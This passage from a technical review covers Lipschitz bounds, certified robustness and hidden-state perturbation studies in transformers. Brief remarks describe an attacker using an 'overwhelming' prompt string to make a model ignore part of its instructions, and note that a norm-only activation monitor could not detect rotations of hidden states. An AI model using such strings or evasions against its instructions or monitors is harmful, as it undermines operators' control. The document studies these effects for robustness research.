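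Cosine attention limits the scores, but scaling a query to length 1 has a slope of one over the query's original length, which grows without limit as the query gets shorter. The proof by Li and colleagues therefore assumes a minimum length for queries and keys, which they note the architecture doesn't enforce. *ModHiFi* has the same gap in the residual stream.

Qi and colleagues introduced *CenterNorm* in 2023 in LipsFormer, a transformer for images. CenterNorm subtracts the mean from a vector and applies learned gains, as LayerNorm does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore close to the largest gain, even for vectors near zero. However, long inputs stay long, so CenterNorm doesn't supply the fixed radius that ordinary attention needs for a finite Lipschitz constant. LipsFormer therefore also replaces ordinary attention with a form of cosine attention.

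## Do the sensitivity bounds survive in a whole model?

Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of the individual layers gives a valid bound for the whole network, but a transformer has so many layers that the product is usually too large to rule anything out.

### How the constants multiply

If one function stretches a change by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch it by at most 6. When a network adds the outputs of two functions, their constants add. Each attention or feed-forward part of a pre-norm transformer adds an update $g(x)$ to the residual stream $x$. The stream itself passes through with constant 1, so if the update has constant $\kappa$, the part as a whole has a constant of at most $1+\kappa$. For $N$ parts in sequence,

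$$\mathrm{Lip} \le (1+\kappa_1)(1+\kappa_2)\cdots(1+\kappa_N).$$

The Llama-style model has 32 blocks with two parts each, so $N = 64$. If every $\kappa$ is 3, the bound is $4^{64}$, about $3\times10^{38}$. A guarantee that the output moves by less than 1 would then cover only input changes shorter than $3\times10^{-39}$, which is below the smallest number that 32-bit floating point can hold at full precision. To keep the bound at 10, every $\kappa$ would have to be at most 0.037.

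Proven bounds for attention are much larger than 3. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measures a change to a text by the largest change to any one token. In this measure, the bound of 201 from the earlier example holds for a whole attention head, at any text length. But with $\kappa = 201$ in all 64 parts, the product exceeds $10^{147}$.

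The product of the constants can be exact. In a network without normalization, if every update were $3x$, each part would quadruple the stream and 64 parts would multiply any change by $4^{64}$. Usually, though, successive layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies horizontal changes by 4 and vertical ones by 1/4, and the next does the opposite. The product of their constants is 16, yet the two layers together leave every change as it was. Methods that account for how the stretched directions align give tighter bounds, but computing a network's exact constant is computationally hard.

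### A transformer trained with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the product small by limiting the weights throughout training. They removed the normalization layers and changed the rest of the architecture in three ways:

1. Each part takes a weighted average, $(1-\frac1N)\,x + \frac1N\,g(x)$, instead of adding $g(x)$ to $x$.
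2. Attention divides its scores by the number of entries in a query instead of by the square root of that number, and divides its output by 3.
3. The feed-forward parts use GELU divided by 1.129, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The averaging alone greatly reduces the combined bound, to $(1+\frac{2}{64})^{64} \approx 7.2$ for 64 parts with $\kappa = 3$. But it also shrinks every update to a 64th of its size, so a network that needs larger updates has to learn larger weights.

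To limit the weights, Newhouse and colleagues trained with Muon, an optimizer whose steps have a known maximum size. With their settings, no step can raise a matrix's largest singular value by more than the learning rate $\eta$. After each step, they bring the matrix back under a chosen limit $\sigma_{\max}$. *Spectral normalization* does this by scaling down the whole matrix. Their own method, the *spectral soft cap*, mainly reduces the large singular values. It replaces each singular value $\sigma$ by

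$$\sigma' = \sigma - \alpha\sigma^3, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \sigma'' = \sigma' + \alpha\sigma'^3.$$

A computer can do this with a few matrix multiplications, without computing the singular values. For small $\sigma$ the two cubic terms almost cancel. A step can push a singular value above the limit, and the method uses the smallest $\alpha$ that brings the largest possible value back to it. With a limit of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, for instance, $\alpha$ is 0.159. A singular value of 1.1 then returns to 1, while one of 0.2 falls only to 0.19998.

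The weight norms then determine the Lipschitz bound in two passes through the network. The calculation uses the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the Euclidean norm divided by $\sqrt d$, and takes its maximum over the tokens. The first pass computes how large the activations can get at each layer, starting from embeddings with RMS norm at most 1. The second pass multiplies the sensitivities. After a part with constant $\kappa$, a bound of $L$ becomes

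$$\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)L + \tfrac1N\,\kappa L.$$

$\kappa$ depends only on the weights for a feed-forward part, but for attention it also grows with the square of the activation limit from the first pass.

The paper's formula for the feed-forward part divides by 1.129 one time too many, because GELU was already divided by that factor to make its Lipschitz constant 1. This makes the bounds too small, by about 6% when all weight norms are 1 and by a factor of at most 4.3 for 12 feed-forward parts with larger weights.

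### What the bound costs in accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues trained language models on web text, each with 145 million parameters and 24 attention and feed-forward parts. The table compares some of them with an ordinary transformer and with LipsFormer, which the team adapted from images to text. Token accuracy is the share of next tokens that a model predicts correctly.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
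|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than the baseline, with a perplexity of 156 compared with 27. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and raised the bound to $10^{264}$, an average factor of $10^{11}$ for each of the 24 parts. Without any limit on the weights, the modified architecture diverged during training.

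Small bounds are easier to reach in shallow networks. A model with three blocks and 2 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They also compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate but had bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. As an attacker made larger changes to the images, the classifier with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly.

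### What the small activations show

On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation entry in the $10^{264}$ model exceeded 160, so no token's RMS norm did either. But with every weight norm at its limit of 16, the bound's first pass allows the RMS norm to reach about $10^{20}$ by the last layer. The second pass then gives a total of roughly $10^{274}$, an exponent not far from the published one. This worst case requires the vectors at every layer to point in the direction that the layer stretches most, which clearly doesn't happen on ordinary text.

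The true sensitivity could still be large. Even if no input could push the RMS norm above 160, the same calculation would give a bound of about $10^{100}$, because it still multiplies the constants of 24 parts. Small activations can also change quickly. The function $\sin(10^6x)$ stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches a million. Newhouse and colleagues didn't measure the slopes of their language models or search for inputs that exploit them, so the actual constant of the $10^{264}$ model is unknown.

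The comparison with the baseline's 148,480 is also weak evidence about sensitivity. Because the baseline has normalization layers, rescaling its weights could make that number much smaller without changing any output. Newhouse and colleagues see a more practical use for small activations in running models with low-precision numbers.

### Which networks have useful certificates?

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of work on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds. Such a bound turns the lead of the top logit into a certificate for the input. If the logits have Lipschitz constant $L$ and the top class leads by $m$, no input change shorter than

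$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can alter the chosen class. The review illustrates this with one image from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a lead of 10.2 on it but lost the whole lead within a distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image.

The formula also shows why a Lipschitz bound means little without the lead. Dividing all logits of the model with the $10^{264}$ bound by $10^{264}$ would reduce the bound to 1 and leave the model's accuracy unchanged. But every lead would shrink by the same factor, so the tiny certified radii would not change.

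The successful designs are mostly convolutional image networks, which combine neighbouring pixels with fixed learned weights. Many of them use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so have a Lipschitz constant of 1. LipNeXt, an image network that replaces learned convolutions with shifts of the image and orthogonal matrices, has reached a billion parameters. But according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification. This fits the experiments by Newhouse and colleagues, whose models trained stably without normalization but had useful bounds only at low accuracy.

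Other ways of certifying a network have their own drawbacks. Exact verification either proves that no change to the input within a given radius alters the prediction or finds one that does. This problem is NP-complete for common networks, so the computation needed can grow very quickly with network size. *Randomized smoothing* runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any model, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and greater certainty requires more runs.

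Even a correct theorem can yield a false certificate if the software computes $L$ incorrectly. The usual method for finding a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates $L$ and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a reference implementation that certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although attacks succeeded within the certified radius. Newhouse and colleagues use the same method, and their weights under spectral normalization exceed the limit by about 10% in practice. That hardly matters for training, but a strict certificate would need an upper bound on every weight norm.

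### Why a radius in embedding space may cover no change of text

Every pixel of an image can change slightly, so a certified radius of 0.24 covers infinitely many images. Replacing a token in a text swaps one row of the embedding matrix for another. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other row, it covers only the original text.

If rows are about 1.8 apart, as in the earlier example of an untrained matrix, a certificate of radius 1 does not cover replacing any token with another. Training moves some rows closer together. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds pairs of tokens whose embeddings are close enough that swapping them hardly affects the model, but these are a small fraction of all possible substitutions, and the rest shift the embedding by more than the certified radius. The paper's analysis covers only the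 first layer and is explicitly heuristic.

A certificate for text can count edits instead. *CluCERT* (2025) defines its radius as the number of tokens an attacker can replace without changing a classifier's prediction. LipsLev, a similar method by Luo and colleagues for convolutional text classifiers, also counts insertions and deletions. It trains the classifier so that a single-character edit can change the gap between two class scores by at most 1.

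If only one token is replaced, a developer may be able to test every case instead of relying on a theorem. A 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,256 allow about 12.8 million such replacements, few enough to run a small model on each. Replacing two tokens allows about $8\times10^{13}$ prompts, so a guarantee for two or more replacements requires a proof.

Edit certificates suit narrow classifiers, such as a filter that labels prompts as harmful. A general language model should often change its answer when someone inserts the word "not", so guaranteeing that no single edit changes the answer would make the model less useful. An embedding radius is still meaningful for changes that don't come from the text, such as rounding errors.

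### Local bounds

A local bound can be much smaller than the global constant, but a certificate needs the largest slope in a whole neighbourhood of the input.

For networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, an optimization program can find that maximum exactly, but Luo and colleagues report that this works only for small networks. CLEVER, a method that needs less computation, samples slopes around the input and extrapolates to the largest one. It gives tighter numbers than multiplying layer constants, but it is an estimate and could miss a steep region that wasn't sampled.

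### Rounding errors in a large transformer

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every layer introduces small errors, which later layers may amplify. Budzinskiy and colleagues derive a worst-case estimate for the total error of a pre-norm transformer. They multiply the new error from each part by the factors $1+\kappa$ of all the parts after it, then add up the results.

In their analysis, the amplification slows as the residual stream grows, because normalization is less sensitive to changes in longer vectors. Suppose the shortest residual vector after part $m$ has length at least $c\,m^\upsilon$, for some positive $c$ and an exponent $\upsilon$ between 0 and 1. Then $\kappa$ at that part is at most about $\chi/m^\upsilon$, where $\chi$ depends on the weight norms and on $c$. The table applies this bound to 64 parts with $\chi = 3$.

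| Growth of the shortest residual vector | Largest $\kappa$ at part $m$ | Product over 64 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\upsilon = 0$) | 3 | $3\times10^{38}$ |
| Square root ($\upsilon = 0.5$) | $3/\sqrt m$ | $6\times10^{13}$ |
| Linear ($\upsilon = 1$) | $3/m$ | 48,000 |

Square-root growth is typical early in training, while linear growth occurs when successive updates push the stream in the same direction. So the same weight norms can give very different bounds, depending on how long the residual vectors are.

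As with the minimum norms in *ModHiFi*, nothing in the architecture enforces the assumption about the shortest vector. The formula also sets no explicit limit on second-order errors. Omitting that limit is reasonable for tiny rounding errors, but not for larger changes that an attacker might choose.

Budzinskiy and colleagues tested the analysis on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) by comparing 32-bit calculations with 64-bit ones on 100 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The weight norms were so large that $\chi$ was far above 1, and they call the resulting bound "practically vacuous". The measured errors grew slowly with depth.

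The analysis predicts how rounding errors scale better than it predicts their size. Multiplying the matrices that write to the residual stream by a common factor should leave the relative error unchanged, provided the stream grows by the same factor. This held in a randomly initialised GPT-2 XL. In the trained model, the stream's behaviour changed somewhere between factors of 2 and 5, and the error no longer grew in proportion. The experiment did not rescale the embeddings, so it changed the function the model computes, whereas rescaling everything in the stream would not.

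### Proofs that a small transformer ignores part of its input

A proof can also skip small changes altogether and cover a whole set of texts. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, developed an algorithm that tries to prove that a model's next token stays the same whatever somebody writes in one part of the prompt. They call the model *overwhelmed* by the rest of the prompt. The proof has three steps:

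1. It finds the largest share of attention that the free part of the prompt can receive. If $F$ is the largest possible sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the free tokens and $G$ the smallest possible sum for the fixed ones, this share is at most $F/(F+G)$.
2. From this share and the weights, it computes a limit $W$ on how much any logit can differ between two versions of the free part.
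3. It runs the model on one version and measures the top logit's lead over the second. If $W$ is less than half the lead, no version can change the most likely token.

A long fixed part helps because it takes attention away from the free part. If all scores were equal, 25 free tokens among 500 would receive 5% of the attention.

Stambler and colleagues tested this on a transformer with a single layer and hidden states of 512 numbers, trained on news articles. The fixed part had up to 500 tokens and consisted of random tokens, sentences from the news dataset, or the phrase "what is it" repeated many times. The free part was a passage from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*, and the proofs covered only reorderings of its tokens. The limit $W$ hardly changed until the whole prompt reached about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply, and dropped again at about 350. For some of the longer prompts,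 the algorithm proved that the order of the free tokens made no difference to the next token. Testing every ordering could not have established this, because the 24 words of the *Hamlet* passage have more than $10^{21}$ distinct orderings.

The paper also gives an algorithm for arbitrary free text, but the experiments don't use it. Reorderings are easier partly because the paper defines normalization using the mean and variance of each coordinate across all the tokens, so new words in the free part would also rescale the fixed part. A standard LayerNorm normalizes each token separately and wouldn't have this effect.

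A proof that a model ignores an attacker's text would be reassuring, but Stambler and colleagues point out that an attacker could use an overwhelming string to make a model ignore part of its instructions. They could extend the method to deeper models by using the Lipschitz constants of further layers, but they call the resulting bounds "too loose to be useful in practice".

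## How far can a hidden state move before the output changes?

A single linear map turns the final hidden state into logits, so there is an exact formula for how far that state must move to change the top token. For earlier layers, researchers mostly rely on estimates and experiments.

### The exact distance at the last layer

Suppose token $k$ has the highest logit. Moving the final hidden state from $h$ to $h+\Delta h$ changes its lead over token $j$ by $(w_k-w_j)\cdot\Delta h$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead cannot fall by more than $\|w_k-w_j\|\,\|\Delta h\|$, so token $k$ stays on top as long as

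$$\|\Delta h\| < r = \min_{j\neq k}\frac{z_k-z_j}{\|w_k-w_j\|}.$$

No larger radius would be correct, because if $j$ is the token that gives the minimum, a move of length $r$ in the direction $w_j-w_k$ produces a tie between $j$ and $k$. The vectors for which token $k$ scores highest form a region with flat walls, and $r$ is the distance to the nearest wall. *DeepFool* (2015), a method for fooling image classifiers, uses the same formula for linear classifiers.

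The nearest boundary at which the top token changes may be with a token other than the runner-up. If the second token's logit trails the top token's by 2 and their unembedding rows are 1 apart, the hidden state is 2 away from the boundary between them. If a third token trails by 3 but its row is 2 away from the top token's, its boundary is only 1.5 away.

If rows are 1.8 apart, as in an untrained matrix, a token whose logit is 5 higher than any other has a radius $r$ of 2.8. The Llama-style model's normalized hidden state has length 64, so turning it 2.5 degrees in the worst direction can change the top token, even though that token was about 150 times as likely as any other. Random noise is much less effective because, in 4,096 dimensions, typically only about 1/64 of a random move's length is towards any given boundary where the top token changes. A model can therefore withstand a lot of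 random noise and still have a small $r$.

The formula applies to $h$, after the final normalization. RMSNorm allows one step further back, because dividing the residual vector $x$ by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest. With $\tilde w_i = g\odot w_i$, the exact distance for the unnormalized vector is

$$\min_{j\neq k}\frac{(\tilde w_k-\tilde w_j)\cdot x}{\|\tilde w_k-\tilde w_j\|}.$$

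Multiplying everything written to the stream by $c$ also multiplies this distance by $c$, so the distance is meaningful only relative to $\|x\|$. In the example, with gains of one, the distance is 4.3% of the vector's length. A move of any length within the effective null space leaves the ranking almost unchanged, though it still acts as a temperature. With LayerNorm, the formula is exact only if the learned offset is zero.

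*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) extends the certificate to nonlinear networks. It replaces the row distance with the largest slope of $z_k-z_j$ within a ball around the input, and the certified radius cannot exceed the radius of that ball. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) applies the same restriction to decoding text from hidden states, where a slope limit that holds in a small neighbourhood cannot certify a move beyond it. It also points out that preserving a whole sequence depends on the smallest margin over all positions, so a large margin at the tenth percentile is not enough. For hidden states deep inside a transformer, it is hard to find a slope limit that is both valid and small, because whole-model Lipschitz bounds are far too loose.

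### How far the probabilities can move

The certificate protects the most likely token. When a model samples its output, the other probabilities matter too. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) bounds their change without any approximation. Let $s$ be the range of the logit changes, meaning the largest change minus the smallest. If the top token's lead exceeds $s$, it stays on top. The total variation distance, which is the most by which the probability of any set of tokens can change, is at most $\tanh(s/4T)$ at temperature $T$. A move $\Delta h$ gives a range of at most $D_W\|\Delta h\|$, where $D_W$ is again the largest distance between two rows, so

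$$\text{total variation} \le \tanh\!\left(\frac{D_W\,\|\Delta h\|}{4T}\right).$$

With $D_W=1$ and a temperature of 1, moving the hidden state a distance of 1 changes the probability of any set of tokens by at most 0.245. At a temperature of 0.5, the limit is 0.46.

The paper compares kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. It uses the result on the top token to explain how a kernel can agree with a reference on more than 98% of prompts and still change the top token on more than 20% of the prompts in one subset. When two tokens are almost tied, a small difference in the logits can swap them.

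### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose another radius, the *Token Constraint Bound*. They start from the derivative of the output probabilities with respect to $h$, which is $J = (\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W$. Row $i$ of this matrix is $p_i(w_i-\mu)$, where $\mu=\sum_j p_jw_j$ is the average unembedding row weighted by probability. Dividing a chosen tolerance $\tau$ by the Frobenius norm of $J$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) gives

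$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\tau}{\|J\|_F} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i-\mu\|^2}}.$$

The intended meaning is that a move shorter than $\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}}$ changes the vector of probabilities by a length of at most $\tau$.

Liu and colleagues computed this quantity for Llama 3.1 8B. On 309 diverse prompts, its correlation with the *effective vocabulary size*, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, was 0.95. The effective vocabulary size is 1 when one token has all the probability and $n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. On 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the correlation with effective vocabulary size fell to 0.08, while the correlation with the top token's lead over the second was 0.62.

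Both patterns follow from the formula. If $n$ tokens share the probability equally and their rows are about equally far from $\mu$, the radius grows like $\sqrt n$. If one token has most of the probability, $\mu$ lies close to its row and the other probabilities are tiny, so the radius grows as that token's lead grows.

The correlation of 0.95 is evidence against using the radius as a safety margin for the top token, as Liu and colleagues describe it. On the diverse prompts, the radius tended to be largest where the model's prediction was least certain, and it had a correlation of −0.40 with the lead. When many tokens are nearly tied, a small move changes each probability only slightly but can easily change which one is largest. In these cases the exact distance $r$ is close to zero, while $\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}}$ is large.

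### Why the radius is only an estimate

Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "to a first-order approximation". Softmax is almost flat at a confident output and steep near a tie, so a radius calculated only from the slope at the starting point doesn't account for how the slope changes as the state moves.

A two-token example shows how large the error can get. Suppose the tokens' rows are a distance 1 apart and the tolerance is 0.1. If the top token's logit leads by 20, the other token has a probability of about $2\times10^{-9}$ and $\|J\|_F$ is $2.9\times10^{-9}$, so the Token Constraint Bound is about $3\times10^7$. But moving the hidden state a distance of 20 in the right direction produces a tie, and moving it any further in that direction changes the top token.

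| Lead of top token | Move that produces a tie | Move that changes the probabilities by 0.1 | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.4 | 1,560 |
| 20 | 20 | 17.4 | 34,000,000 |

For confident outputs, adding 1 to the lead adds 1 to the true distances but multiplies the estimate by about 2.7.

Liu and colleagues set the tolerance to 1.0 in their experiments. Two probability vectors are never more than $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. A change of length 1 can lower the top token's probability from nearly 100% to 29% while raising another token's to 71%, so even an exact radius with this tolerance would not guarantee that the top token stays the same.

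The paper reports a real case much like the two-token example. On one grade-school math question, a prompt that asked the model to decompose the problem algebraically led to a wrong answer with a lead of 11.29 and a radius of about 49,450. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an extremely stable error. If the runner-up held nearly all of the remaining probability, their figures imply that the two rows are about 1.1 apart, so a move of about 10 would change the token. If the gains are one, no two normalized vectors in this model are more than 128 apart, so the reported radius would cover every hidden state the model can produce, including those that lead to the right answer.

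The measure may still help in choosing between prompts. Prompts that Liu and colleagues revised to raise both accuracy and the radius had a worst-case accuracy of 0.65 under small changes, compared with 0.40 for prompts selected by perplexity. But the measure's average doesn't separate robust questions from fragile ones. On the MMLU exam, it was 772 for questions the model answered with 90% accuracy and 1,983 for questions it answered with 40% accuracy.

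### Turning a hidden state and changing its length

Some changes to a hidden state do far more damage than others of the same length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compares two kinds of change in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model that uses LayerNorm. Each hidden state was either rotated in a random direction without changing its length, or scaled up or down without changing its direction. The angle and scaling factor were chosen so that both changes moved the vector the same distance, and the changes were applied to every token at layers 8 to 15.

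Hidden states in these layers usually have norms of 15 to 25. At a norm of 20, a displacement of 1 corresponds to a rotation of 2.9 degrees or a 5% change in length. A displacement of 5 corresponds to a rotation of 14.4 degrees or a 25% change in length.

The table shows the increase in loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, where the unmodified model's loss is 4.11 nats. It also shows the drop in accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model should give the grammatical version a higher probability. The unmodified model does so for 89.5% of the pairs.

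| Displacement | Loss increase, rescaled | Loss increase, rotated | Accuracy drop, rescaled (points) | Accuracy drop, rotated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 | 22.1 |

At a displacement of 1, rotating the hidden state raised the loss about 40 times as much as rescaling it did. At a displacement of 10, the rotated model's loss was 11.2 nats, worse than a uniform guess over Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens (10.8). Rescaling did more harm to subject–verb agreement. A rotation of 5 almost doubled the loss but hardly affected agreement, while rescaling by the same distance lowered the agreement score by 20.4 points.

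Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm of a hidden state carries information about sentence structure. They found a correlation of 0.14 between a token's norm and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, which fell to 0.04 after random rescaling. This is weak evidence, because the original correlation accounts for only 2% of the variance, and random rescaling reduces any correlation with the norm.

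They also restored parts of the original computation to see where the loss increase came from. Restoring the attention outputs undid 28% of the increase from rotation and 15% of the increase from rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs undid 14% and 30%, respectively.

### Why length matters despite normalization

Each block of a pre-norm transformer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so it may seem surprising that rescaling a middle layer does anything. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a coordinate of the stream can grow very large without much effect on what the next block computes. The effect appears when that block adds its output. Suppose someone multiplies the stream $x$ by $\alpha$ at one layer. The next block reads the same normalized vector as before and writes the same update $u$, so the stream becomes

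$$\alpha x + u = \alpha\left(x + \frac{u}{\alpha}\right).$$

Apart from the small constant $\varepsilon$, later blocks and the final normalization are unaffected by the overall scale of the stream. Rescaling a middle layer by $\alpha$ therefore has the same effect on the output as dividing every later update by $\alpha$. Halving a hidden state, for example, doubles the relative weight of everything that later blocks add. If the hidden state $x$ has length 20 and the next update is perpendicular to it with length 10, the update turns the stream by 27 degrees, or by 45 degrees if $x$ is halved first.

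Rescaling a whole network has no such effect, because it multiplies every update by the same factor.

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a block cannot adjust its update to the stream's length, because normalization has removed that length from its input. An update of the right size for an average token will be too weak for a token with an unusually long vector and too strong for one with a short vector. In their alternative architecture, each update grows in proportion to the stream's current length, so how far it turns the stream no longer depends on that length. The model keeps the length separately and uses it as a temperature. Rescaling a middle layer in such a network would change the output's confidence but not the ranking of the tokens.

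### Conflicting results for RMSNorm models

Vardhan and Teja found that rotation also raised the loss far more than rescaling in two other LayerNorm models. At a displacement of 2, the increase from rotation was 57 times that from rescaling in Pythia-1.4B and 33 times in OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small displacements. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains the difference.

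Other RMSNorm models do not behave like TinyLlama. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested ten instruction-tuned RMSNorm models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Guda set aside the unembedding direction of the predicted token and up to 28 directions along which the prompts differed most, which left a component with thousands of dimensions. At an early layer, one intervention shuffled this component's coordinates and flipped signs at random, which changed its direction but kept its length. The other halved the component.

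Scrambling moved the next-token distribution by 2.85 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, and halving moved it by 0.047. In a separate test with 84 varied prompts, 6.1% of the generated texts were identical to the originals after scrambling and 38.8% after halving. Halving left more texts unchanged than scrambling did in all ten models. Most of the changed texts were still coherent.

The interventions differ in size, which exaggerates the contrast. Scrambling makes the component almost perpendicular to its old direction, which moves it by about 1.41 times its length, while halving moves it by half its length. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so size alone could account for a factor of 8 out of the measured 60. Halving the component also turns the whole hidden state, by about 18 degrees if the component's length is 90% of the hidden state's. Guda's experiment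 therefore suggests that direction matters more in these models, but it doesn't measure how much more.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, changed a hidden state's direction but kept its norm exactly fixed. They had a model reason step by step, collected its hidden states, and pasted each one into a run in which the model had to answer directly. For each question, they separately averaged the states that led to the right answer and those that didn't. They then rotated one late hidden state of the direct run to point along one of these averages.

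In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy over 25 tasks was 46% without intervention, 80% with the successful average and 9% with the unsuccessful one, although the two averages were only about 27 degrees apart. In Qwen 2.5 7B they were 21 degrees apart, and accuracy was 82% with the successful average and 16% with the unsuccessful one. A monitor that only checks the norm at that layer could not detect either rotation. Building these directions requires knowing the correct answers, so the method does not offer a way to improve answers to new questions.

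RMSNorm alone therefore seems unlikely to explain TinyLlama's result. The result could also arise if TinyLlama's hidden states are much shorter than Pythia's, because a fixed displacement can then shrink a vector almost to zero. Comparing the models at displacements that are the same fraction of the hidden state's norm would test this.

### Plateaus with sharp edges

Later layers can also undo a change. In one of Guda's tests, rotating a subspace of about four dimensions turned that part of the hidden state by about 102 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, that part had returned to within 2 degrees of its original direction in all seven models without a mixture-of-experts design. Recovery was weaker in most of the mixture-of-experts models, which process each token with only some of their parameters.

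*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studied a related effect, called *activation plateaus*, by rotating a hidden state at an early layer without changing its norm and measuring the response near the end of the network. Small rotations of hidden states from ordinary text had little effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) instead moved step by step from one prompt's hidden state to another's. The output hardly changed within long stretches, the stable regions, and changed sharply at their boundaries. Randomly initialised models had no stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

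Plateaus make a model tolerant of small disturbances, but they also make local slopes misleading. The slope in the middle of a plateau is close to zero, so a first-order estimate of how far the hidden state can move before the output changes is very large, however close the boundary is. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* similarly describes an ideal robust classifier as almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. For such a classifier, a global Lipschitz constant gives too small a distance because the steep transitions determine it, while the slope at a single point gives a distance that is too large.

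### How far steering stays predictable

*Steering* means adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a chosen vector $v$ to a hidden state while the model runs, usually to strengthen or weaken some concept in the output. If the vector is added after the final normalization, logit $i$ changes by exactly $\alpha\,w_i\cdot v$. The top token $k$ then stays the same until $\alpha$ reaches the smallest value of $(z_k-z_j)/\big((w_j-w_k)\cdot v\big)$ among the tokens $j$ whose logits increase relative to that of $k$. At earlier layers, researchers often assume that the effect is proportional to $\alpha$.

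*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests how far this assumption holds. It expands the model's loss along the steering direction, with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ for the first three derivatives:

$$\mathcal L(\alpha) \approx \mathcal L(0) + s_1\alpha + \tfrac12 s_2\alpha^2 + \tfrac16 s_3\alpha^3.$$

The effect counts as linear while the sizes of the last two terms add up to at most a fraction $\tau$ of the linear term. Solving for the largest such multiplier gives

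$$\alpha^* = \frac{3}{2|s_3|}\left(\sqrt{s_2^2+\tfrac83\,\tau\,|s_1|\,|s_3|}-|s_2|\right).$$

With $s_1=1$, $s_2=2$, $s_3=6$ and the post's default tolerance of 0.5, the radius $\alpha^*$ is 0.37. This is another estimate, since it drops terms beyond the cubic, as the post acknowledges. It is also more limited than a safety radius, because the output may change a great deal within $\alpha^*$ if the slope is steep, and $\alpha^*$ is zero if the slope is zero, even when the loss hardly changes.

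The author tested the formula on eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and seven methods of finding directions. The correlation between predicted and measured radii ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. At a multiplier of 1, a common default, the effect failed the linearity test on a median of 92% of inputs across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a range of 52% to 100%. The meaning of a multiplier of 1 depends on the lengths of $v$ and the hidden state, so the 92% may not apply to other set-ups.

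The radius was a poor guide to choosing the steering strength in an unlearning task, which aims to remove a model's dangerous knowledge but keep its general abilities. The standard recipe steers along ten directions with a fixed multiplier. It removed the knowledge and kept general ability above the required level, even though the multiplier was between 3.1 and 53.7 times the radius, depending on the tolerance. Using the radius itself as the multiplier, to stay in the linear range, removed less of the knowledge, and general ability still fell below the required level at every tolerance.

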